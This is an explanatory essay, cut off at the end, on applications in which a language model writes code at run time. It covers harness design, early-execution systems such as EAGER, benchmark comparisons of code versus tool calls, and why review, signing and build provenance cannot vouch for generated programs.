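# Programs Written by a Language Model at the Moment They Run

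## What does it mean for a program to be written only when it runs?

In runtime code generation, a language model writes a program in response to a live request, and the application runs it with no release step in between. A language model is a statistical system that continues the text it receives. Because its training text includes a lot of source code, it can continue a request for a program with the program. Developers of ordinary software write the code first, test it and ship it as an artefact, a fixed, identifiable file or package that people can examine before anyone runs it. An application that generates code at run time also ships as an artefact, but for part of its work that artefact contains only the means of getting a program.

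An app that tabulates stock trades might let users upload CSV files (plain-text tables with a comma or semicolon between the values) from their brokers. Every broker lays out its files differently. One heads the price column "Price" and another "Kurs", and one puts the day before the month. The app can show a model the first lines of a file, ask it for a parser that fits, and run that parser, so the developers don't have to write one for each broker and another whenever an unknown layout turns up. Riza, a company that sells an isolated environment for running untrusted code, promoted nearly this use in 2024 as "just-in-time programming". Plushcap's *October 2024 Summaries* (2024) describes Riza's version, in which a model writes a script on the spot to extract data from a user's file, with no prior review or tests. *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026), from the hosting company Cloudflare,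 lists file transformation among the uses of a service for running such code.

The part that the developers do write and ship is the harness. It prompts the model, runs the generated program and handles the result. For the trades app it needs about ten lines:

```
def tabulate_trades(file):
    prompt = INSTRUCTIONS + FUNCTIONS + first_lines(file, 20)
    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = model.sample(prompt)
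        try:
            code = extract_code(reply)
            rows = run(code, file, timeout=10)
            return check_columns(rows)
        except Exception as error:
            prompt = prompt + reply + str(error)
    raise CannotReadFile(file)
```

For a file from a German broker, the model might return this:

```
import csv
source = open("trades.csv", encoding="utf-8")
records = list(csv.DictReader(source, delimiter=";"))
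def number(text):
    return float(text.replace(".", "").replace(",", "."))
trades = [{"ticker": r["Symbol"], "quantity": number(r["Stück"]),
           "price": number(r["Kurs"])} for r in records]
```

### The loop, step by step

| Step | Settled before release | Varies with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the prompt | Instructions, required columns | The sample of the file |
| Describe the functions | Names, types, descriptions | Usually nothing |
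| Sample | Choice of model and its settings | Every token of the program |
| Extract the code | The marker to look for | Whether the reply contains it |
| Run | Environment, permissions, time limit | What the program does |
| Return errors | Maximum number of attempts | The error text, the attempts needed |
| Use the result | The column check, the display | The rows |
| Discard | The rule for deleting or logging | Usually nothing |

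The prompt is the text the model will continue, and the developers wrote most of it long before the user arrived. In *Improvised Software*, Scanferla describes the prompt used in Superego, his personal-database app. It includes the function's purpose, the template the function should follow, and an instruction to use a particular date utility. He added that instruction because the models he tried kept getting dates and time zones wrong.

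The prompt also tells the model which functions the program may call. In smolagents, a library for building agents (programs that let a model act in several steps), each function has a name, a description and types for its inputs and output. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the library writes these into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Varda, Pai and Gupta's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* uses a TypeScript interface, a compact list of typed functions, for the same purpose. Its example is a chat room with three functions, which read the history, subscribe to new messages and post a message. The developers choose the functions, but the text the model produces determines which ones the program calls, in what order and inside what loops.

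The model produces that text by sampling. It works in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats the process with the longer text. Two requests with the same prompt can therefore yield different parsers, one that uses Python's csv module and one that splits the lines with its own code. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a new file still changes the prompt, so the program may change too.

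The reply may wrap the code in explanation, so the harness has to extract the code by looking for a separator. Hugging Face specifies that in smolagents the separator should match the example in the system prompt. This step used to fail often. In *Dynamic Code Orchestration*, Del Vecchio, Perrault and Furmanek (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for ten versions of each of 164 small functions from HumanEval, a set of programming problems that come with unit tests. In 15% of the replies, they could not confidently tell code from commentary. Of the roughly 1,400 that remained, 61% compiled and ran correctly, or a little over half of all replies. The model is several generations old, so these percentages should not be taken as current, but the kinds of failure still explain features of a harness. Some programs imported libraries that the prompt had forbidden, and some looped forever, which is the reason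 for the time limit.

A Python harness can run the extracted string by calling exec(). Real Python's *exec()* defines it as a built-in function that executes Python source, given as a string or as compiled code, and accepts an optional dictionary to hold the names the code defines. After the program above has run, the harness would find the table in that dictionary under "trades". The related function eval() computes only a single expression, and compile() prepares text for execution without running it. OpenMV's *Dynamic code* warns that a string passed to exec() can do anything the calling script can do, including deleting every file on the device. Many services therefore run the program in a sandbox, a separate environment that restricts what it can reach.

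If the program crashes, the harness adds the error message to the prompt and samples again. If the model guessed a column name wrong, for example, the error names the missing column, which is often enough for the model to fix the program. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation for its Python sandbox tool, describes a model that keeps rewriting and rerunning failed code until it succeeds. Scanferla also has the TypeScript compiler check the code before it runs and sends any errors back to the model. Harnesses usually cap the number of attempts; Imankulov limits a smolagents agent to fifteen steps.

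The loop fixes only mistakes that raise an error. If a parser swaps quantity and price, its table still passes a check on column names and reaches the user. Scanferla concedes that he has no solution for such subtle mistakes, and adds that code with a single user never gets the field-testing that shared software gets from its many users.

Once the harness has the rows, it no longer needs the program. In the sketch above, "code" is a local variable and disappears when the function returns. Varda and colleagues present the same pattern as an advantage, with each request getting a fresh environment that runs one snippet and is then thrown away. Programs are discarded by default, but developers can choose to keep them. An agent in smolagents, for instance, logs every step of its run.

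The first experiments left much more of the application unwritten. Del Vecchio and colleagues built a text editor whose shipped code did little more than draw the window and menu. Clicking "Open" sent a written instruction to ChatGPT 3.5, and exec() added the returned function to the running editor. The first version of that function overwrote whatever text was on screen. While the editor was running, the researchers added a sentence to the instruction asking for a warning, and the next click produced a function that gave one. A half-joking Python library called gremllm appeared a year later. The post *Gremllm* (2025) shows a counter object with methods such as add_seventeen() that no one defined. When a program calls such a method, the library gets the code from a model and executes it immediately.

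### What "does not exist until it runs" means

Taken literally the phrase is slightly wrong. In the ordinary case the whole text exists before the first instruction executes, only not for long.

When the software is released, the program does not exist yet, so the repository has no file for a reviewer to open. Nobody could work out the program's text in advance, because it depends on the user's file and on the draws made during sampling. The model writes it token by token after the request arrives. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Executing as You Generate*, timed seven models on four sets of Python tasks. Subtracting execution time from their totals gives an average writing time of about 0.4 seconds for the fastest pairing of model and task set and about 35 seconds for the slowest.

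Some time then passes between when the program is complete and when it runs. How long depends mostly on where the harness runs the code. Sun and colleagues measured an overhead of about one millisecond for handing code to a Python session that was already open. Varda and colleagues say that starting an isolate, the lightweight JavaScript environment Cloudflare uses, takes a few milliseconds, while booting a container, a heavier package with its own file system, takes hundreds of milliseconds.

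An automatic check can run after the model writes the program and before the program executes, but a person usually has no time to read the code because a user is waiting. Some harnesses stop and show the program to somebody, but they then lose much of the speed for which developers chose the pattern. "Written only when it runs" therefore means that the text does not exist at any time when people normally inspect software. The text may still be readable and may leave a trace.

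### Running a program before it is finished

Recent work removes even the short interval between writing a program and starting to run it. An interpreter runs each statement while the model writes the next one. Running a half-written program would be unsafe with a human programmer, who goes back and edits earlier lines. But a model that writes token by token never changes a token it has already produced, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, each complete statement is final as soon as it appears.

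Their system, EAGER, does this for Python. A parser checks the stream of tokens for complete top-level statements. After the first line of a function body, the text already parses, but another line may follow. In ambiguous cases like this, EAGER waits for one more token. Finished statements go into a queue, and a persistent session runs them in order and keeps all variables. In the German broker's parser, the third statement would read the whole file while the model was still writing the function that converts decimal commas.

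The gain follows from simple timing. In the serial arrangement the user waits for generation plus execution. With overlap, statement *i* finishes at

e(i) = max( d(i), e(i−1) ) + s + x(i),

where d(i) is the moment the parser recognises the statement as complete, s the set-up cost of one call and x(i) the statement's running time. The maximum is there because a statement needs both its own text and the end of its predecessor. Suppose five statements each take 400 milliseconds to write and 100 to run, and ignore the set-up cost. Serial execution takes 2,500 milliseconds. With overlap the last statement arrives at 2,000 and finishes at 2,100, since the first four have run in the meantime. Overlap can also lose time, if many small calls cost more to set up than one large one.

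In tests that replayed stored programs at fixed speeds, EAGER hid 89.8% of execution time on average. Users would notice a smaller gain, because generating the program takes up most of the wait. With Docker containers, total waiting time fell by 1 to 6% at 20 tokens per second and by 9 to 35% at 200. The best error-free result with a live model was a cut of 37.3%, or about half a second (from 1,440 to 903 milliseconds), on plotting tasks.

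Failing programs gain more, because EAGER can stop the model as soon as an error occurs. On the three data-oriented task sets, the error typically came about 35% of the way through the code, and a serial harness would let the model write the other 65% anyway. One model's average time on failing programs in financial-analysis tasks dropped from 13.2 to 3.3 seconds. Repair from the truncated program also worked better on those three sets, by 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points. On a fourth set, about version-specific library calls, four of the seven models did worse, apparently because the missing code would have held useful clues. Sun and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the original error did not come back, whether or not the answer was right.

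Some statements should not run before the program is complete. If a program sends a message in line three, before the model has written the condition meant to govern it, no later line can recall the message. EAGER therefore waits for the complete program when it finds code that starts processes, changes files, uses the network, depends on the clock, or calls exec() or eval(). By default, it recognises such code by matching the names of standard-library modules against a denylist, so anything the list fails to name can still run early. Sun and colleagues call this gate conservative, but leave the list's completeness as a separate question. They also state that EAGER controls when code runs without restricting what it can do.

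A second system, JitGen, has no such gate in its published pseudocode. It runs each top-level statement as soon as the next one begins. The preprint *Grammar-Guided Incremental Method for Efficient LLM-Generated Code Execution* (2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, compares JitGen with ordinary execution on 113 small Python tasks. With JitGen, all six models produced their first output sooner, and the rate of correct answers did not change. Total time fell by roughly a factor of ten for one model and hardly at all for two others. The prompt told the models to put the main logic at the top level and to import nothing. These instructions suit JitGen, but they also excluded most of the statements for which a gate matters from the test.

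With early execution, "the program did not exist before it ran" becomes literally true. The first statement acts on the user's file before the model has written the last one, so no one can check the whole program before it starts to have effects.

*Generative Compilation* (2026) passes unfinished programs to a compiler while the model is still writing, so it can find faults early without running anything. *TomasuLLM* (2026) goes further than EAGER by predicting an agent's next action and performing it before the main model requests it. The result stays hidden from the task until the system commits it.

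### Neighbouring practices

Several older or more familiar techniques also produce code shortly before it runs, or use a model to write it. Three questions help distinguish them from runtime code generation: whether the program's text was fixed before the user's request, whether a person sees it before it runs, and whether it is the same for every user. For the trades parser, the answer to all three is no.

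| Practice | Fixed before the request? | Does a person see it first? | Same for every user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades parser | No | No | No |
| Coding assistant, then release | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Just-in-time compiler | Source yes, machine code no | Source yes, machine code no | Source yes, machine code not always |
| eval() on a template | Yes, apart from inserted values | Yes, the template | Yes, the template |
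| JSON tool call | Function yes, arguments no | Yes, the function | Yes, the function |
| Text-to-SQL | No | Depends on the app | No |
| Generated web interface | Not on first use | The result more often than the code | No |

A coding assistant may use the same model and write the same parser, but a developer receives the text, can read and test it, and releases one version to everybody. A hurried developer may skip the reading, but the file stays in the repository, where the next person can read it. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* explains that the tool gives the user a finished answer, whereas an assistant would give them a snippet to run.

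Programs that a language model writes at run time are most likely to be confused with the output of just-in-time compilers, because the term "just-in-time" is now used for both. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs, and may tailor the translation to the paths that execution takes. The machine code is new each time, but it has to preserve the meaning of source code that developers wrote earlier. A language model has no such source code, only a request in ordinary language that several different programs could satisfy. In *A-JIT*, Marron and Barr (2026) deliberately extend the analogy from specialising machine code to specialising the software's logic.

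In Marron and Barr's hybrid design, a developer marks a function as a "hole" and states its types and conditions, for example that zero rainfall in an American weather record must become "none" in the metric one. When execution reaches the hole, the system looks for a stored example with the same input. If it finds no match, it has a model either produce the output value or write the function. The program's structure is fixed and only the holes vary. A function written this way can later be added to the source code under version control. Marron and Barr give one worked example and report no measurements.

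With a template, the developer writes an expression such as "price times quantity" in advance, and the application later inserts two numbers and calls eval(). Only the numbers are new when the program runs. But if a user can type arbitrary text into the template, the user can write new code, which is the case OpenMV warns about.

It is less clear whether JSON tool calls count as programs written at run time. In a tool call, the model names one predefined function and supplies its arguments in JSON, a plain data format, and the harness runs the function. Hugging Face offers both kinds of agent. Its CodeAgent writes and runs Python at each step, while its ToolCallingAgent executes no code written by the model. When a model chooses twenty tool calls in a row, nobody has fixed their order in advance, so the model is arguably writing a program one line at a time. But each call runs a function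 that developers have written and could test, and the harness regains control after every call. The model also can't write its own code for loops, arithmetic or text handling.

The answers for text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query, are the same as for the trades parser whenever the app hides the query. Text-to-SQL is best treated as runtime code generation in a narrow language. A query can do only what the database account allows, which limits harm if the account can only read data, but only weakly if it can delete data. Scanferla calls Superego's question-answering feature "basically a text-to-SQL variant" with a more expressive language, since the generated TypeScript can also draw charts.

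Generated web interfaces change category over time. When a Superego user asks for a custom view of a running log, the model writes a component in React, a library for building web pages, and the user judges the calendar and charts that appear. The code is new when it is first displayed, but once the app has saved it, it is older than every later request. The answer to the second test can change too, as with Superego's conversion functions, which translate data from the sports service Strava into the user's own format. The app, still an early version for technical users, displays the generated code. Scanferla plans to hide the code and show a few sample conversions instead, and that redesign of one screen would change the answer for the same function.

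Generating a whole system for one customer does not count as writing a program only when it runs. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) have coding agents build a complete key-value store (a simple kind of database) from scratch for a given workload and set of machines, refining it against a growing suite of tests. No two deployments need share any code, but each store is finished and tested before it serves its first live request.

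## Why do developers let a model write code at the moment of use?

Developers usually have good reason to finish and test a program before the first live request if they can. They have a model write the program at run time when they don't know at release what form the task will take, when a calculation is safer to run in an interpreter than to work out in the model's own text, or when one program can replace a long series of tool calls.

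### When the task's form is unknown at release

The trades app belongs here. Its developers could ship parsers for a hundred brokers, and the app would still fail on the hundred-and-first.

Predefined tools have the same weakness. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), which deals with digital models of buildings, compares agents that write code with ReAct, an older pattern in which a model alternates written reasoning with calls to fixed tools. A ReAct agent can do only what its tools allow, whereas an agent that writes code can look at how a file is organised and write its next program to suit. Ready-made tools help an agent that writes code, but it can manage without them.

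Sometimes developers don't even know in advance what the code will be for. Varda and colleagues describe Zite, a platform whose users explain in a chat what they want automated. A model then writes the TypeScript that connects, for example, a calendar to a payment service, and the user never sees the code.

This benefit is hard to measure because the alternative is often an app that can't do the task at all. The benefit also shrinks with use. Once many people have uploaded files from the same broker, the developers know the layout and could write that parser themselves.

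### Arithmetic and loops

A language model adds two numbers the same way it writes a sentence, by sampling likely tokens. It is usually right, but errors compound over a long calculation. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of fifty additions at 90% accuracy each, which would all be correct less than 1% of the time. Even at 99.99% per addition, the model would add a column of 10,000 numbers correctly only about 37% of the time. If the model writes a loop instead, a Python interpreter adds the whole column correctly.

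In 2022, the usual way to have a model solve a word problem was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few solved examples with the reasoning written out in words, and the model then writes its own reasoning and answer for a new problem. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) instead wrote the reasoning in the examples as Python statements with meaningful variable names and left out the answers. The model then wrote a program for the new question, and an interpreter ran it to get the answer.

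Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, correctly answered 65.6% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. The gap was much larger when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL still reached 61.2%. They also compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large numbers. In 16 cases it was nearly identical, so the errors came from the arithmetic rather than the plan.

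Program of Thoughts works in much the same way, and Chen and colleagues also tested it on financial questions. It beat chain of thought by around 12% on average across eight datasets. On FinQA, where amounts often run into the millions, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

Keeping the reasoning in words and passing each equation to a calculator is simpler than generating programs, but it helped less in tests by Chen and colleagues. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, while generated programs reached 71.6%. They blame the rigid step that finds the equations in the text and corrects them.

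These scores are out of date. When Chen and colleagues added GPT-4, chain of thought solved 97.0% of one set of simple word problems and programs solved 97.4%. On FinQA, however, writing programs still raised GPT-4's score by almost 16 points. The more recent comparisons below test function calls and multi-step tasks, so they don't show how large the arithmetic gap is for current models. I expect it to matter most for long calculations and large tables, because errors compound there.

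An interpreter also runs a wrong program exactly as written. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another financial dataset. In 47% of them the model had assigned the wrong value to a variable, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% the program had both errors. They also suspected that programs were not the best choice for questions that depend on common sense.

### One program in place of many tool calls

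With ordinary tool calls, the model has to run again after every result. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, a design in which each action is a Python program. The program can call several tools, loop over a list and pass one tool's output to the next. The model then receives the program's output or error message and may write another program.

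They tested 17 models on 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. The best model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON calls and 53.7% with calls in plain text. It needed 5.5 turns on average with code and more than 7.5 with either alternative. Code gave the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The open models of the time were too weak for a meaningful comparison, since none solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

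Companies that sell models and hosting now promote the idea mainly as a way to save tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains the saving with an agent connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside systems. A user asks the agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. With tool calls, this happens:

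1. The model writes a call that requests the document.
2. The harness fetches the transcript and puts all of it into the model's context, the text the model processes at its next step.
3. The model writes a second call, which updates the Salesforce record. The transcript is an argument of this call, so the model has to write it out again, token by token.
4. The harness runs the call, and the model tells the user that it is done.

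The transcript has gone through the model twice, once as input and once as output. For a two-hour meeting, Anthropic estimates an additional 50,000 tokens, and points out that the model may make mistakes while copying. With generated code, the model writes something like this instead:

```
transcript = drive.get_document("sales-meeting")
crm.update_record("lead-881", notes=transcript.text)
print("Transcript attached")
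```

The meeting transcript passes from one service to the other as a variable inside the execution environment. Only the line the code prints returns to the model, so a four-hour meeting uses no more tokens than a ten-minute one. The model also never receives the transcript, which Anthropic counts as a privacy benefit.

Anthropic's best-known figure, a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes instead from loading fewer tool definitions. An agent connected to many services normally receives the definition of every tool before it reads the request. Anthropic arranged the tools as files, and the agent opened only the ones it needed. This saving doesn't require generated code. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search function that loads definitions on demand. It reduces a set-up with more than fifty tools from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700,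 and the model can still make ordinary tool calls.

The same post reports that when Claude called its tools from a program, average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by three to five points on two tests. The saving from code itself is much smaller than 98.7%, but it is closer to what the transcript example illustrates.

Cloudflare calls its version Code Mode. Varda and colleagues report that turning an MCP server's tools into a TypeScript interface can cut token use by 81%, but they name no task, model or success rate. Cloudflare's *Code Mode Example* gives "up to 80%", also with no supporting test. The savings depend heavily on how many tools the agent started with, and the figures are of little use unless we know whether the agent still finished the task.

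### What independent tests found

In *Code Execution with MCP*, Sezer (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer two questions about a web page, using a server with 63 tools. The model succeeded every time, both when it called the tools directly and when it wrote code to call them. Code used 77% fewer tokens in total, even though the model's output more than doubled because it had to write the program. The average answer took 7% longer with code. As in Anthropic's headline case, much of the saving must have come from leaving out the full tool definitions, since the code version received only tool names and very short descriptions.

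In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a larger test and chose the analysis in advance. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools for billing, chat, calendars and similar services. A program checked whether the model had left the simulated systems in the right state.

| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with code | Code, return formats removed | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code |
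|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in success is small enough to be chance, but all three models used far fewer tokens. Rai also measured the saving from code separately, by having a small model pick the relevant tools beforehand, which removed most of the tool definitions. Qwen still used far fewer tokens with code (5,703) than with JSON calls (15,099).

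The fourth column matters most to a developer. In the main test, the description of each function included a handwritten note on what it returns, such as a list or a dictionary with certain keys. Without these notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with tool calls. A model that makes one call at a time can look at each result before it continues, but one that writes the whole program first has to guess the format, and an early error stops the rest of the program. Rai wrote the notes himself and tuned them on similar tasks, and his tools answered instantly, so real services may give different results.

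The widest comparison of models comes from the consulting firm PwC. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 function-calling problems. Eleven of them scored at least as high with code as with JSON calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. But the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters "\n" instead of actual line breaks, which made the code invalid Python.

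Code had a clearer advantage when one request needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when a request needed up to 70, but failed every problem that needed 100. With code it still made all 100, because a loop is the same length for 7 items as for 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls with either method. Code used more tokens than JSON until a request involved about 26 calls, because its prompt had longer instructions. The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so the test measures whether a model can write correct calls, not whether it can use the results.

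Running code can raise an agent's average score without making it dependable. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step product tasks, all evaluated models scored higher and cost less when they could run code. But on the strict measure, which requires success in all three attempts, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored below 70%, and the worst scored 21%.

Writing code can also lead to worse results. *ReCode* (2025) compares CodeAct with ReAct in three simulated environments, two of them text worlds and one an online shop. CodeAct had the lower average for all three models tested, by 24 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and cost about a third more per task, although two of the three models did better with it in the shop. The comparison isn't independent, because *ReCode* presents a method that competes with both, but the result makes sense. In a text world, the agent has to open a drawer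 before it knows what is inside, so there is little point in writing ten steps when the second depends on what the first reveals.

### Costs, and when something simpler is better

Anthropic acknowledges that running generated code requires a secure environment with a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which adds work and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid. In 2022, Chen and colleagues blocked all further imports because their model could have produced code that deletes directories. They acknowledged that this might make the method less useful for other tasks.

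Hosting adds a fee, which Cloudflare lists at $0.002 per day for each different program it loads, waived during the beta. For an application that writes a new program for each of a million requests, the fee would come to $2,000, plus computing time. Varda and colleagues consider this negligible next to the cost of having a model generate the code. That is fair when comparing it with other generated code, but a function shipped with the application has neither the hosting fee nor the generation cost.

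Tool calls are the better choice for a single lookup with a short answer. Anthropic also recommends them for tasks where the model should read every intermediate result, such as judging the tone of each customer complaint before deciding what to do. In Rai's results, they were also the better choice for tools with undocumented return formats, at least with weaker models.

Shipped code is better when the developers already know the task. If most users of the trades app use the same three brokers, three ordinary parsers will be faster and cheaper, and the developers can test them. The app can keep the model for new layouts. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents can save a working function and reuse it.

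### How widely developers use it

By late 2026, the pattern was readily available and in commercial use. *RubricRefine* (2026) describes it as a first-class option in open-source agent frameworks and production documentation. Anthropic's Claude for Excel uses it to read and change spreadsheets with thousands of rows. Cloudflare offered it to paying customers as a beta, and Patel and colleagues note that the company's documentation still marked its Code Mode tool as experimental in June 2026.

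Evidence of how much people use it is weaker. The largest number comes from Zite's co-founder, who credits Cloudflare's service with letting the platform handle "millions of execution requests daily". Zite is a Cloudflare customer, and the statement appears on Cloudflare's own blog. The number also counts executions, and a Zite app may run thousands of times after a model writes it once.

In the *E-Bench* benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used code for more than 90% of their interaction when they had the option. In deployed systems, however, JSON tool calls remain the dominant interface, according to Patel and colleagues. They may well be right, but they cite only one memory system as evidence, and some of them helped build it.

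## What can no longer be inspected before the program runs?

Before releasing the trades app on a Monday, its developers may have read every line, run analysis tools over the code and signed the installer. On Thursday a user uploads a file from a German broker, and the model writes seven lines of Python that did not exist when the developers did this.

Controls on shipped software assume that the file somebody checks is the file that later runs. Developers usually confirm this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short numbers calculated from all the bytes of a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

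### Six controls and the bytes they need

| Control | What it establishes | Fixed bytes it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Human code review | Someone besides the author read the change and accepted it | The change, as stored in the repository |
| Static analysis in the build | A tool found no faults of the kinds it looks for, or a developer accepted those it found | The source files or the compiled program |
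| Code signing | The holder of a particular key signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | The file that reaches the user |
| Dependency inventory | Which outside packages the software contains, and in which versions | The finished package |
| Build provenance | Which source and which build system produced the file | The source revision and the finished file |
| Reproducible build | Independent builders get the same file from the same source | The source, the build tools and the finished file |

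In a code review, a second developer reads a proposed change and an explanation of its purpose. If the author then edits the code, many teams require a new approval because the old one applied to different text. On Monday the German parser does not exist yet, so a reviewer can read only the prompt that will be used to generate it and the check its output will have to pass.

Static analysis loses less, because a tool can examine seven lines of Python in a fraction of a second, wherever they come from. But analysers raise many false alarms, and in a normal build a developer decides whether each reported fault is real. Nobody can do that while a user waits, so the harness has to accept or reject the program by a fixed rule. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One argue in *STELP* (2026) that the whole usual sequence of security work, from static analysis during coding to simulated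 attacks before and after release, may not suit systems that must execute code as soon as a model has written it. They also propose their own execution engine for such systems, so they have an interest in showing that the usual methods fall short.

To sign an application, the publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. For the trades app, the computer can verify the installer and the Python interpreter. But the interpreter then receives the parser as a string, and normally nothing checks that string against a signature. The harness could sign each program as soon as the model finishes it, but the signature would show only that the program came from the harness and was not changed on the way.

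Even for shipped software, a signature shows where a program came from, not that it is safe. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe app found at more than 50 organisations. The app was signed, which at first kept static detection from flagging it.

A dependency inventory, or software bill of materials, lets a company find every product that contains a faulty package. A generated program can import a package that isn't on the list, as ChatGPT 3.5 did for Del Vecchio and colleagues even when they told it not to. The inventory still works fairly well if the program runs in an environment with a fixed set of packages and no way to install more. The developers can then list every package that a generated program could import, although they don't know which ones a particular program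 will use.

Build provenance is a signed record of the source revision, build system and settings used to produce a file. It is useful because it lets an investigator trace the file to source code that somebody could have reviewed. A harness can keep a similar record for each generated program, with the prompt, the model version and a hash of the code. An investigator who followed that record would find a prompt, a user's file and a series of random draws, but no reviewed source.

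Reproducible builds guard against an intruder on the build server who adds code during compilation. Reviewers of the source would not see the added code, but someone who compiled the same source on a clean machine would get a different file. When a language model writes a parser, the same prompt can produce two different versions without any tampering, so a difference is no longer a warning. If the two versions did match, this would show only that the model tends to write that text, since there is no source code that the parser ought to match. Developers can store a program and compare later runs with the stored copy, but only after the model has written it.

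### The argument from the missing artefact

The losses have a common cause, which a short argument can make explicit:

1. A release control supports a statement about a particular artefact, which its bytes identify.
2. The statement covers a later run only if the code that runs is that artefact, or follows from it in a way that preserves its meaning.
3. Before the request, the generated program is not an artefact, and it does not follow in this way from any artefact that exists.
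4. So no statement made at release about a particular artefact covers what the generated program does.

Without the second half of premise 2, the argument would also wrongly discount a review of source code that a just-in-time compiler later translates. A prompt doesn't fix a program's meaning as source code does. For example, two parsers can both satisfy the same prompt even if one skips a row with a missing price and the other enters a zero.

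A reviewer who has an ordinary program's code can work out what a certain kind of input will lead to, even though new inputs make the program do new things and no reviewer sees them all. A reviewer of the trades app can't do this, because they don't have the code that determines how the app treats the user's file.

Premise 1 is easier to attack, because a reviewer can sometimes show that every program a harness could run will have a given property, without knowing which program it will run. Suppose the harness runs generated code in an environment with no network connection. A reviewer can then establish on Monday that the parser generated on Thursday won't send the user's trades to anyone over the network, provided that the environment works as intended.

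General statements of this kind mostly describe limits and seldom cover correctness, since no restriction on files or networks stops a parser from swapping quantity and price. The argument therefore applies to assurance about what a particular program does, but not to assurance about what no program in that environment can do. Much of the practical security work on these systems is meant to strengthen the second kind of assurance.

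### "But anyone can read the code"

A more direct objection is that runtime code generation may make a model's behaviour easier to inspect, because the generated program is text. When a model acts through a series of tool calls, a reader sees each call only as it comes up, since the tenth may depend on the result of the ninth. The process that selects the calls is a calculation over billions of numbers rather than text. A program sets out the steps in advance, including what will happen under conditions that may never arise, in a language that millions of people can read.

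The argument that generated code can be read before it runs is largely right when the comparison is with a model acting directly. It is weaker when the comparison is with shipped software, because readable code gives assurance only if a competent person reads it before it runs. The obstacles to such a reading are the time available, the volume of code and the choice of reader.

If the model writes a parser in five seconds and a person takes two minutes to read it before it runs, the user waits 125 seconds instead of five. Early execution, as in EAGER, makes it impossible to read the whole program before it starts running.

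When a model writes a new program for every run, each run needs its own review, so the total review time grows with the number of runs. A reused program needs only one review. If that review takes *R* hours and the program runs *N* times, it works out to *R*/*N* hours per run. For a parser that takes two hours to review and runs a million times, that is 7.2 milliseconds per run. If the app instead generates a new parser for each of the million requests, and a reader spends only two minutes on each, the reviews take two million minutes, or about 33,000 hours, which is roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

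By the same arithmetic, reading every generated program takes less time than the two-hour review when there are few requests. At two minutes per program, the two take equally long at sixty programs. If an accountant uses such a tool thirty times a year, somebody could read every program in a total of one hour.

A company with a million requests could also read a random sample. If readers examine 3,000 programs, which takes 100 hours, and find no faulty ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% are faulty. That still allows for nearly 1,000 faulty programs in the million. The estimate also assumes the readers recognise every fault. The sampled programs have usually run by the time anyone reads them, so sampling helps to improve the prompt but doesn't protect the users whose programs were wrong.

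A more promising way to reduce the volume is to have people approve only the programs that could do serious harm. In *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends human approval when code changes data, calls an outside service or could destroy something. If 1% of a million programs met any of these conditions, reading them would take about 333 hours, which many companies could manage. The trades parser only reads a file, so it would need no approval. But on a platform like Zite, whose users want to connect calendars and payment services, nearly every program would need it. Something also has to sort the programs first, and a mistake there could let a dangerous program run unread.

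Finding someone suitable to read the program is also difficult. An ordinary code reviewer knows the language and has an explanation of what the code is for. The user of the trades app knows what the table should contain but probably can't read Python. The developer can read Python but is absent when the program runs and may have no right to see the user's trades.

### How carefully people approve code

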